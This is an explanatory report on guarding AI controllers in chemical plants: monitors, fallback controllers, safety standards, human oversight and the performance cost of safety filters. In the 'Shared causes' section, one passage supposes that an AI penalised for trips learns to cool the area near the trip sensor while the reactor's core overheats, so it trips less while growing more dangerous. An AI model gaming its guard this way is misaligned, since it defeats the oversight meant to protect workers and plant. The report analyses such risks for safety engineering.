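Some systems have no separate safety function and rely on the control logic for safety. If such a system uses the second architecture, the monitor and the old controller must provide safety as well as reliability. Winther and Fredriksen's three claims about returning control to an old controller apply to this case.

Whether the monitor can hand over control in time depends mainly on how fast the process can change. The air temperature in a large building may take many minutes to drift out of range. In the simulated reactor that Bo and colleagues studied, a mixture that is too concentrated exceeds its temperature limit within about ten seconds even at full cooling, so the monitor would have to track concentration as well as temperature to act in time.

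The old controller has seldom had to start from the edge of the safe region, so its record is weak evidence that it can keep the plant safe from there. Winther and Fredriksen suggest using control barrier functions to support both the claim that it can and the claim about the monitor.

If the AI, the monitor and the old controller run on one computer, the AI could use up the memory the old controller needs and make it fail. Engineers have to rule out faults like this whenever they show that a safety function is independent, so Winther and Fredriksen regard the task as familiar, though not trivial.

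They prefer the first architecture but consider the second viable in many situations. In a hazardous process plant, the second would rely on an ordinary control system, and the current edition of IEC 61511 lets analysts claim that such a system reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most. An AI that maximises profit on the example reactor would let the temperature reach 200 °C about 1.9 times a year. If the monitor and the old controller prevented nine in ten of these events, the reactor would still reach 200 °C about once in five years. To claim a larger reduction, the owner would have to build and assess the monitor and the old controller as a safety instrumented system.

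### Simplex and run-time assurance

Pairing a clever controller with a simple one is an older idea than the current interest in AI. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, writes that Sha's Simplex architecture switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one, keeping the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second.

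*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. A faster program may be too complicated to verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter them, then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and the system never takes much longer than bubble sort plus the time allowed for the fast program.

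Control is harder than sorting because a wrong command affects the plant, whereas a badly sorted list can be thrown away. It may also be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. If so, the command goes through, even if nobody can tell whether it is a good one.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should fly under the normal controller only where the secondary one could keep it stable. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault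 the designers have allowed for. Winther and Fredriksen's three claims largely overlap with these.

In aviation this approach is called run-time assurance. Winther and Fredriksen cite a 2021 standard from ASTM International that sets out an architecture for aircraft with functions too complex to verify, where checks during operation replace assurance at the design stage.

All these designs assume that the simple backup controller still suits the equipment. Software faults don't change the equipment, but a failed pump or a fouled heat exchanger changes how a reactor responds. A backup tuned for a healthy reactor may then be unable to stabilise the faulty one, and the same fault may have pushed the AI out of bounds.

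### Keeping trust in the AI to a minimum

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the general principles of safety engineering. Engineers have traditionally relied on a critical component only when they understood its behaviour almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they try to trust the AI as little as possible. They guard it with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional components with high assurance.

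In the position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, which cites Winther and Fredriksen, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that as AI makes up more of a system, attention shifts from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe. They call aligning opaque AI models, meaning training them to behave as people intend, an intractable problem. This is a strong claim, and their two-page paper reports no experiments to support it.

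Their account of where guards are hard to build is more useful here. A self-driving car can hardly perceive the road without AI, so its guard may need AI too, which would add a second component that nobody fully understands. When a general language model does almost all of a system's work, even specifying a correct output can be hard. A chemical reactor is relatively easy to guard, because a thermometer, a fixed threshold and a valve can protect it from many of the mistakes an AI could make.

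### How often the AI calls on the safety system

The protection that a guard gives depends on how often the plant needs it. To a first approximation,

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

A hazardous event here means the example reactor passes 200 °C and doesn't shut down. Suppose its safety system fails on one demand in 100. An AI that maximises profit, counting each trip as a €240,000 cost, runs the reactor at about 193.0 °C. An AI that must keep the chance of a trip below 1 in 100,000 per hour runs it at about 191.5 °C.

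| Controller | Setpoint | Demands per year | Average time between hazardous events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 193.0 °C | 1.9 | 52 years |
| Limits the chance of a trip | 191.5 °C | 0.09 | 1,140 years |

Both reactors have the same safety system, and the difference of 1.5 °C makes hazardous events 22 times as frequent. Winther and Fredriksen are right that most of the AI's errors lead only to lost production, since 99 trips in 100 work. But the profit-maximising AI has no reason to avoid trips except the lost production, so it treats the safety system as an ordinary part of the controls and accepts about two trips a year.

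The owner could leave the AI alone and strengthen the safety system instead. To reach 1,140 years at 193.0 °C, the system would have to fail on no more than one demand in about 2,200. That rate falls within safety integrity level 3, while one failure in 100 demands is on the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

A ceiling on the setpoint is probably cheaper. A few lines of conventional code can reject any setpoint above 191.5 °C. The reactor then trips at most about 0.09 times a year, whatever the AI outputs, as long as the ordinary control loops hold the temperature as well as before. Nobody has to prove anything about the AI, but the plant can no longer earn the extra money from running at 193.0 °C.

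A monitor can also reduce the number of demands. Suppose it hands control to the old controller whenever the temperature passes 198 °C. At a setpoint of 193.0 °C, this happens about once a week. If the old controller prevents four in five of the trips that would otherwise follow, demands fall to about 0.4 a year and hazardous events to about one in 260 years. But each handover loses some production, because the old controller has to run cooler.

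### Where the multiplication breaks down

Multiplying demands by failure probability is accurate only when demands are rare compared with tests of the safety system. Many failures are hidden. A valve may stick in March and stay stuck until the yearly test or the next demand, whichever comes first. If such faults occur at a rate λ, tests take place every T years and demands arrive at random at a rate D, the frequency of hazardous events is

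λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)].

The term in brackets is the chance that a demand arrives between the fault and the next test. The formula reduces to the simple product D × λT/2 when D is small, and it approaches λ as D grows, because almost every fault is then followed by a demand before the next test.

With yearly tests, an average failure probability of 0.01 corresponds to one hidden fault in 50 years. The formula then gives one hazardous event in about 90 years for the profit-maximising AI, instead of 52, and one in about 1,180 years for the cautious one, so the cautious reactor is still about 13 times safer. If each failure instead arises by chance when the safeguard is needed, as with a valve that jams on one closure in 100, the simple product is correct.

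IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, therefore puts a safety function that must act more than once a year in a separate high-demand mode and rates it by its dangerous failures per hour. One fault in 50 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is level 1 on that scale. The reactor's safety function is in the low-demand mode at 191.5 °C and in the high-demand mode at 193.0 °C. Retraining the AI could move the function from one mode to the other, so engineers might then have to reassess the safety system even though the AI isn't part of it.

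### Shared causes and lost independence

The calculation also assumes that whatever pushes the reactor past 200 °C has no effect on the shutdown. Suppose that once in 200 years a single event both overheats the reactor and disables the shutdown, such as a technician miscalibrating every temperature sensor in the same way. The profit-maximising reactor then has a hazardous event about every 41 years instead of every 52. For the cautious reactor, the interval falls from 1,140 years to about 170. Shared causes matter most in the plant that otherwise looks safest, because they add the same risk however rarely the AI lets the reactor pass 200 °C.

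Separate hardware prevents some shared causes of failure, but an AI introduces others. A monitor that is itself a neural network may have learned from the same records as the controller and have the same blind spots. The AI may also need live readings from the safety system's sensors, and an intruder could reach the safety system through the data link that supplies them. People can weaken the separation too. For example, an owner who loses €240,000 at every trip may ask for a higher trip point.

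Operating experience also cannot settle whether two components fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that hazardous events happen less than once in 1,140 years, engineers would need more than 3,400 years of operation without one. They have to argue for independence from the design instead, including who built each component, what equipment the components share and who can change them.

The AI may also adapt to its guard by choosing worse actions to avoid setting it off. This can be harmless, as when a controller runs slightly too cool. But if the trip sensor sits near the cooling jacket, a controller penalized for each trip might learn to keep that side of the vessel cold while the middle gets hotter. The reactor would then trip less often even though it had become more dangerous. Keeping the AI away from the safety system's wiring wouldn't prevent this, because the AI affects the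 sensor's reading through the process itself.

### AI inside the safety function

A guard is easiest to justify when it contains no AI. Yet a neural network might recognise a runaway reaction sooner than a fixed threshold would, so some designers will want AI in the safety system. The main international guidance is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It notes that mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged.

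TR 5469 gives an example of how to classify AI by how close it is to the safety function. The reactor cases in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the reactor | May it learn in operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | Deciding when to trip | No |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but makes no decisions | Checking sensors for faults | No |
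| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | Proposing trip points | No |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Choosing setpoints that change how often the reactor trips | No |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | Forecasting product prices | Yes |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. Any class is acceptable at level D, but according to the report, no appropriate methods were known at the time of publication for a Class III system at any other level.

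This is stricter than Winther and Fredriksen's view. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate, and the profit-maximising controller is exactly such an AI. On this reading, the controller may not keep learning while it runs the reactor, even with an independent safety function beside it. To move the controller to level D, the owner would have to show that it is sufficiently separate from the safety function and that something limits its behaviour. A fixed ceiling on the setpoint would be part of that case.

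The two agree on architecture. TR 5469 prefers a system that tolerates failures of the AI to one that relies only on improving the AI. It describes conventional backup controllers, supervisors that keep the AI within limits, and several AI models that vote. It also warns that simple limits on outputs can be so tight that the AI behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using the AI.

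The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 will contain requirements, unlike the technical report it succeeds. According to BSI, the British standards body, industries find it hard to adopt safety-critical AI because existing functional-safety standards don't cover it comprehensively. The first part of the specification, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, sets requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI, and for AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Engineers are to use it with the existing standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

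### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as pumps and compressors. It requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess any safety component whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. It also bans changes to a safety function's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so manufacturers may dispute whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale.

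The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component more broadly, as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A neural network that decides when to trip a reactor clearly fits. An AI that only chooses setpoints has no safety function, so its status depends on whether its failure would endanger anyone. An owner with an independent safety system can argue that it would not, because that system would trip the reactor. The argument is much weaker in the second architecture, where the monitor and the old controller are the only protection.

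Most of the Act's duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" AI. A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that already needs an independent assessment under the EU product laws the Act lists, or if it helps to run certain infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical production is not on the infrastructure list. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

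## The case for leaving the decision with operators

The best argument for having the AI only advise operators is that they know things no sensor reports. A pump may sound wrong, a valve may have stuck last week, or a maintenance crew may be working beside the vessel. An AI that receives only instrument readings can't account for any of this, and neither can a safety filter that uses the same readings.

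"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on other kinds of decision. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This pattern suggests that operators add most when they judge whether something unmeasured makes a change unsafe, and least when they second-guess an energy calculation.

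Advisory use also keeps responsibility clear, because a trained person with authority over the unit accepts each change. If an AI changes setpoints itself, its developer, the plant's owner and whoever set its limits may share responsibility for an accident. But "Moral Crumple Zones" (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for the failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. For their approval to mean much, operators need enough time and information to refuse a change.

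Finally, much of the gain from AI may come from giving operators better information. At Texas City, according to the CSB, the control-room display didn't make it obvious that far more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it. Operators with better information may also lose little by acting more slowly than a computer. If a plant's best operating point changes once a day, an operator who takes an hour to follow a recommendation gets about 96% of the gain from acting at once, but only half if it changes every two hours.

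### Evonik Oxeno's recommendations

Evonik Oxeno, which makes chemicals from hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms, uses an advisory system called COMPAS at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Its applications include an energy-intensive distillation process that separates 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons and a reaction that joins butene molecules into larger ones.

According to Evonik, engineers first simulated the process from physical laws and measured material properties, and checked the simulation against operating data. They then ran it for more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results. A conventional calculation can take hours, but the AI models produce a recommendation within seconds. They use current process data to search for conditions that use little energy and keep the product within specification. A dashboard shows the result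 to the operators, who make the final decision.

The simulations include conditions in which the plant has rarely or never operated, so they give the models far more examples than operating records do. But there is too little operating data to confirm that the simulations are right about those conditions. If they're wrong, the models will learn the error, and operators with no experience of such conditions may not notice it.

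Evonik researchers published the method and results in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026. According to *Chemical Processing*, a trade magazine, they reported that daily steam use in the 1-butene process fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within its limits.

A before-and-after comparison can show that steam use fell, but not that the recommendations caused the fall. The feed, the weather and the condition of the heat exchangers may also have changed. Operators may have saved steam because a screen made them pay more attention to it, and that saving wouldn't need an AI model. For a stronger test, Evonik could show operators the recommendations in randomly chosen weeks and hide them in the others. A record of which recommendations the operators rejected would also show whether their judgement was better than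 the model's.

A fair comparison also has to adjust for output, because a change in output can reduce either daily steam use or steam per tonne of product without making the column more efficient at a given output. Chemical Processing reports the 6% as a fall in daily steam use, whereas Evonik's article reports a fall of about 6% in "specific" consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. Suppose a column needs 20 tonnes of steam a day to stay hot, plus 1 tonne for each tonne of product. Cutting output from 80 to 74 tonnes a day reduces daily steam use by 6%, although steam per tonne rises slightly. Raising output from 80 to 100 tonnes a day reduces steam per tonne by 4%, although daily steam use rises.

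Evonik also reports that carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8%, and its team thinks savings of 9 to 18% are possible in the long term. If the fuel and boilers stay the same, emissions from making steam fall in proportion to steam use, so the 8.8% must include some other change or cover different equipment.

These savings come mainly from smaller margins on product quality. According to Evonik, operators often run such plants with a margin so that the product meets its specification in all circumstances, and COMPAS helps them find where they can use less energy. The most likely result of a bad recommendation is impure butene. The 6% saving is therefore evidence that advice can save energy, but not that operators catch dangerous advice.

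Chemical Processing reports that Evonik is working to move beyond advisory use by developing automatic transfer of the models' results to plant control systems. In Singapore, the wider Evonik group has started an advisory pilot on catalyst life with Imubit, an American AI company. Evonik and Imubit (2026) say they will establish performance baselines during the pilot and review the results before deciding on any further deployment. Even owners who eventually want closed-loop control can use an advisory stage to test a model before it controls anything.

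### Forecasting alarms at Port Arthur

An AI can also warn operators earlier and leave the choice of action entirely to them. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, Honeywell is piloting its Experion Operations Assistant on a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. In preliminary results published in BIC Magazine, the system forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm.

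Five correct forecasts don't show how useful the system is without the number of false alarms, the number of missed events and the length of the trial, none of which the magazine reports. If a system checked the unit once a minute and wrongly predicted an event in one check out of 1,000, it would give about 130 false warnings over 90 days. With five correct warnings in the same period, only about one in 27 would be right, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. An average warning time of 12 minutes could also include a warning that came only two minutes before the event.

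The warning time is also awkward to measure, because an operator who corrects the problem prevents the alarm that would have confirmed the forecast. Engineers can avoid this by first running the system with its forecasts hidden from operators, then comparing those forecasts with the alarms that follow.

False warnings matter more where operators already have too many alarms. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* describes a Romanian refinery with more than 2 million alarms a month. Its engineers used software from Emerson, an automation company, to find and fix the worst sources. Emerson says the monthly total fell below 50,000, which it says meets an industry guideline of no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation. A total of 50,000 would meet that guideline only if the alarms were spread evenly over about 12 operators.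 Removing useless alarms may help operators as much as forecasting the useful ones.

### Honeywell's control-room system for Borouge

At a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, Honeywell has gone beyond using AI only to advise operators. In June 2025, Honeywell and the plant's owner, Borouge, announced a trial aimed at creating an AI-driven control room for full-scale operation (*Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE*, 2025). Borouge declared the proof of concept complete in January 2026 (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026).

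Honeywell (2026) introduced the resulting product, Experion Cognition, in June. The company says it makes "recommendations and automated decisions", and that its AI agents act on the operator's behalf to help resolve abnormal conditions. The product therefore makes some decisions without an operator's approval. Honeywell doesn't list these decisions or say whether the agents can change setpoints or move valves, or can only carry out tasks such as sorting alarms. Operators remain in the control room with a wider range of responsibilities, but the company doesn't specify which decisions are reserved for them.

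Honeywell's chief executive for process automation says the product brings autonomous control rooms "into production". Borouge has more cautious plans to keep demonstrating the technology and assess whether to extend it across Ruwais and its other sites. The announcement mentions potential gains in efficiency and reliability but gives no figures for them. The only measured result it reports is that the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms in several pilots.

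Honeywell also says the system would help plants cope with the retirement of experienced operators, by letting less experienced people run a plant as a veteran would. Relying on less experienced operators weakens the main argument for human oversight. A new operator is less likely to recognise the sound of a failing pump, and may have only the information the agent provides to judge whether to reject its decision.

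### Over-reliance on recommendations

People often fail to use good independent information once they have an automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), using students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate gauges contradicted it.

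Flight-simulator studies of students are weak evidence about trained plant operators, but experiments on simulated process control also found that people accept an automated aid's advice without checking it enough. In "Misuse of automated decision aids" (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults. The participants checked too little of the available information before accepting its diagnoses, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a false one. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

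In a later study by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), aids improved people's performance and reduced their workload compared with manual control. But some participants who accepted false advice had looked at the contradictory readings and either discounted them or failed to take them in, so requiring an operator to open a screen before approving a change doesn't ensure a real check.

A simple calculation shows how good an operator's judgement has to be. Let p be the share of recommendations that are bad, L the loss from accepting a bad one and G the gain from accepting a good one. If the operator rejects a share d of the bad recommendations and a share f of the good ones, the power to reject is worth having when

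pdL > (1 − p)fG.

Suppose the AI recommends running the example reactor 1 °C hotter for an hour, which earns €100, and one recommendation in 10,000 would cause a trip costing €240,000. An operator who rejects half the bad recommendations and 5% of the good ones saves €12 and loses €5 per recommendation on average. If the operator relies on the AI too much and rejects only 10% of the bad ones, the saving falls to €2.40, less than the €5 loss, and the plant would earn more if it didn't require the operator's approval. Requiring approval pays off only if the operator is at least about four times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one.

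If a bad recommendation could cause an explosion, with a loss of €24 million instead of €240,000, even the over-reliant operator saves €240 per recommendation. The case for human approval is therefore much stronger for rare changes with serious consequences than for routine adjustments, provided operators can recognise the dangerous changes.

### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, observed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation takes over routine control and leaves people to handle unusual situations, which require the most skill. But operators develop and keep that skill through routine control. They also learn what normal operation looks like this way, so without the practice they may become worse at noticing when something is wrong.

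Later evidence suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and fly by hand mostly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. Control room operators need diagnostic skill more than dexterity, so the skills most important to their work may also fade faster.

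Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI before and after four centres began using it to help find growths called adenomas. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. As with Evonik's steam figures, this before-and-after comparison doesn't establish the cause, since the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. No comparable measurement exists for chemical operators who have worked with AI advice for years.

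Advisory use should protect operators' skill better than closed-loop control, because they still make each change. That protection disappears if they accept recommendations without first deciding what they would do themselves. A plant could ask them to enter their own choice before it displays the AI's, at least for part of each shift. This would slow decisions but also give the owner a record of whether operators' judgement was getting better or worse.

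### Too little time to judge

Some processes, such as Bo and colleagues' simulated reactor, can pass a limit within seconds, before a person could check anything.

Slower processes leave more time, but much of it can pass before anyone acts. In the reactor whose deviation from 192 °C doubles every ten minutes, full cooling can stop the rise only up to 196.3 °C. An operator who gets a warning at 193 °C has about 21 minutes to start full cooling. A warning at 195 °C leaves only about five minutes to diagnose the fault and respond to it.

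The Center for Chemical Process Safety's handbook "Layer of Protection Analysis" (2001) gives illustrative figures for the chance that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm. The figure is about one in ten when 40 minutes are available. With ten minutes, the range for a simple, well-documented action is from one in ten to certain failure. A 12-minute forecast is therefore valuable mainly if it adds to the time operators already have.

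Emergencies also bring many demands at once. Before an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in just under 11 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds, according to HSE's investigation. They could hardly have assessed an AI's recommendation during those minutes. Designers who rely on operators' approval need to specify what the AI does when nobody answers, since holding the last setpoint isn't always safe.

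### Rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI to make effective human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

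Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action, so it permits closed-loop control. It covers only high-risk AI, so it excludes many systems in chemical plants, and no one has to comply with it yet.

Giving operators a button that rejects a recommendation is easier than getting them to use it at the right moment, and making them aware of over-reliance only partly helps. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues taught some participants about this bias. The training reduced how often they followed wrong advice but not how often they missed events when the aid gave no alert. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. An operator who switches off an AI controller also needs a working fallback.

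In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries issued voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that run physical processes. "Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology" states that people remain responsible for functional safety. It recommends keeping a person in the loop for important decisions and says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. It also warns that relying on AI can erode manual skills, and advises owners to plan for the AI's failure and keep a way to operate without it.

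Operators can probably meet these expectations for slow processes with a manageable number of recommendations, if they practise. When changes occur within seconds, operators can't meet them by approving each change. An automatic guard has to act instead, and people can only choose its limits in advance and review its record.

Owners can test much of this by switching the AI off and measuring how well the operators run the plant. Suppose an AI's advice earns the example reactor an extra €200 an hour. Running without it for one 12-hour shift a month would cost about €29,000 a year, or 1.6% of the annual gain. A plant with several crews would need more of these shifts to give everyone practice. Rare faults are safer to rehearse in a simulator, where trainers can also include false recommendations and record how many the operators accept.

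## How much performance a guarantee costs

A safety guarantee can cost a plant money in three ways. The plant has to keep a margin between its operation and its limits, so it gives up some production every hour. A safety filter blocks some harmless actions because it can't prove them safe before the next action is due. And a controller that isn't allowed to explore freely can take longer to find the best way to run the plant. Engineers can calculate the cost of the margin directly. The other two costs depend on the filter and the learning method, and most measurements of them come from simulations.

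### The margin on the example reactor

Suppose the chance of a trip in any hour must not exceed p. The highest permitted setpoint is

s = L − zσ,

where L is the trip temperature, σ is the standard deviation of the hourly peak, and z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed peak exceeds with probability p. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, z is 4.27. The example reactor trips at 200 °C and has a standard deviation of 2 °C, so it needs a margin of about 8.5 °C and a setpoint of about 191.5 °C.

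Without the guarantee, an AI that counts each trip only as €240,000 of lost production runs the reactor at about 193.0 °C. It earns about €10,244 an hour after the cost of trips, compared with €10,145 under the guarantee, so the guarantee costs about €100 an hour. That is 1% of total earnings, but 41% of the €244 an hour that the AI adds by raising the setpoint from 190 °C without the guarantee.

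The table gives the highest permitted setpoint for stricter and looser limits, and for a reactor whose temperature varies half as much.

| Highest chance of a trip in an hour | Setpoint if σ is 2 °C | Setpoint if σ is 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 193.8 °C | 196.9 °C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 192.6 °C | 196.3 °C |
| 1 in 100,000 | 191.5 °C | 195.7 °C |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 190.5 °C | 195.2 °C |

At a standard deviation of 2 °C, tightening the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 costs about €88 an hour after the savings on trips, and tightening it to 1 in 1,000,000 costs another €96. At 1 °C, the same two steps cost about €33 and €47. A limit of 1 in 1,000 costs nothing, because an AI that counts the cost of trips would choose a cooler setpoint anyway.

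### Earning more by reducing variation

If better control halves the standard deviation to 1 °C, the setpoint can rise from 191.5 °C to 195.7 °C under the same guarantee. The extra heat is worth about €427 an hour, or €3.7 million in a year of continuous running. Without the steadier control, a reactor at 195.7 °C would trip about once every 60 hours. An AI can therefore add value by reducing variation, without loosening the limit. In this example, the steadier reactor runs hotter under a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 than the more variable one under a limit of 1 in 1,000.

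Steadier control also makes the guarantee cheaper. If the temperature's standard deviation is 1 °C, an AI with no risk limit would choose about 196.3 °C and earn only €33 an hour more than one that keeps the risk to 1 in 100,000.

Halving the standard deviation is demanding because it requires removing three-quarters of the variance. Suppose half the variance comes from feed changes, which an AI could predict and cancel, and half from disturbances it can't affect. Even perfect prediction would then reduce the standard deviation only to 1.4 °C. The setpoint could rise to 194.0 °C, which would be worth €250 an hour.

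Some of the margin may be unrelated to normal variation. The reactor's fallback for a cooling fault has to start 5 °C below the trip temperature, and allowing for normal variation as well lowered the setpoint to 187 °C. Halving the standard deviation raises the setpoint to 191 °C, an increase still worth €400 an hour, but recovering any of the other 5 °C requires faster detection or stronger cooling.

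Underestimating the temperature's variability also matters more when the margin is narrow. If engineers estimate the standard deviation at 1 °C but it is really 1.2 °C, the reactor trips about 19 times as often as they promised. The same 0.2 °C error makes trips about five times as frequent in the more variable reactor.

### Worst-case and risk-aware margins

A worst-case controller keeps a plant within its limits for every disturbance up to a stated size, while a risk-aware controller accepts a small, stated probability of breaking a limit. Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, argue for the risk-aware approach because they consider worst-case designs too conservative, and less effective when the noise is unbounded.

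Under a normal distribution, the reactor's temperature has no maximum. If engineers treated a deviation of 10 °C as the worst case, they would have to run the reactor at 190 °C and would earn about €145 an hour less than at 191.5 °C. Even then, the peak would exceed 200 °C about once in 400 years.

The risk-aware margin depends heavily on what engineers assume about rare events. Esmaeili and colleagues use a formula that sets the margin at k standard deviations, with

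k = √((1 − ε)/ε),

where ε is the accepted probability of breaking the limit. This formula is valid for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, and that generality is expensive. For a 1% chance it gives 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution, so the reactor would have to run at 180.1 °C instead of 195.3 °C. For 1 in 100,000 it gives 316 standard deviations, or a margin of 632 °C, which is impossible. Most of the performance in the reactor example therefore comes from assuming a normal distribution.

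A plant with several limits must also divide the accepted risk among them. If the reactor had ten limits that equally shared a total risk of 1 in 100,000, each would get 1 in 1,000,000. Under a normal distribution, this would lower the setpoint by about 1 °C and cost €98 an hour, so extra limits are fairly cheap.

Esmaeili and colleagues also object to filters that correct one action at a time. Such a filter accounts only for the next moment, so it may intervene often and can leave the plant stuck in a poor operating state. They propose learning a safe controller alongside the performance-seeking one and calculating how much weight to give each at every step. They illustrate the method with a simulated example.

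### Actions that a filter cannot prove safe

A sound filter blocks every unsafe action, but it may also reject safe ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the filter usually calculates a region containing every state the action could lead to, and passes the action only if the whole region is safe. To be certain of including every possible state, the calculation normally includes some impossible ones too. If the only unsafe states in the region are impossible ones, the filter rejects a safe action. A filter that is far too cautious permits only trivial actions, such as keeping a car parked at the side of the road.

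More calculation can reduce this error, but the filter has to finish before the next action is due. One precise method, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. According to Krasowski and colleagues, when computing the full set of safe actions takes too long, the only feasible option is to switch to a failsafe controller prepared in advance. That controller may be much more cautious than the situation requires.

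Checking more often also reduces the number of blocked actions. Suppose the inlet of the 10 m tank can close instantly, but only when the filter runs. With hourly checks, the filter has to block a rise of 2 m/h whenever the level is above 8 m, but with checks every 15 minutes, it can allow the same rise up to 9.5 m.

### Filtered controllers compared with unfiltered ones

Krasowski and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered controllers on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a small drone in place in two dimensions. They used five versions of common learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times from different random starting points. Every filter relied on the same invariant set, so differences in performance came from how the filter changed an unsafe action:

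- Replacement swaps it for another safe action, either one drawn at random or one from a failsafe controller.
- Projection changes it to the nearest safe action.
- Masking lets the controller choose only from safe actions in the first place.

The filtered controllers never left the safe set, while the unfiltered ones still left it at times after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, controllers that used replacement scored higher on average than those that used projection or masking, and their filters intervened less often.

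Filtered controllers did best when training also subtracted a constant penalty from the reward each time the filter intervened. With this penalty, both replacement and projection beat the average of the unfiltered controllers on the drone task. Projection did much worse than replacement without the penalty. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because projection moves an action only to the edge of the safe set, where the controller often has few safe actions left for the next step.

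With continuous actions, masking lost performance because the researchers approximated the safe actions by a box centred on the middle of the full range, and the controller could not use safe actions outside it. The approximation worked well for the pendulum but gave mixed results for the drone.

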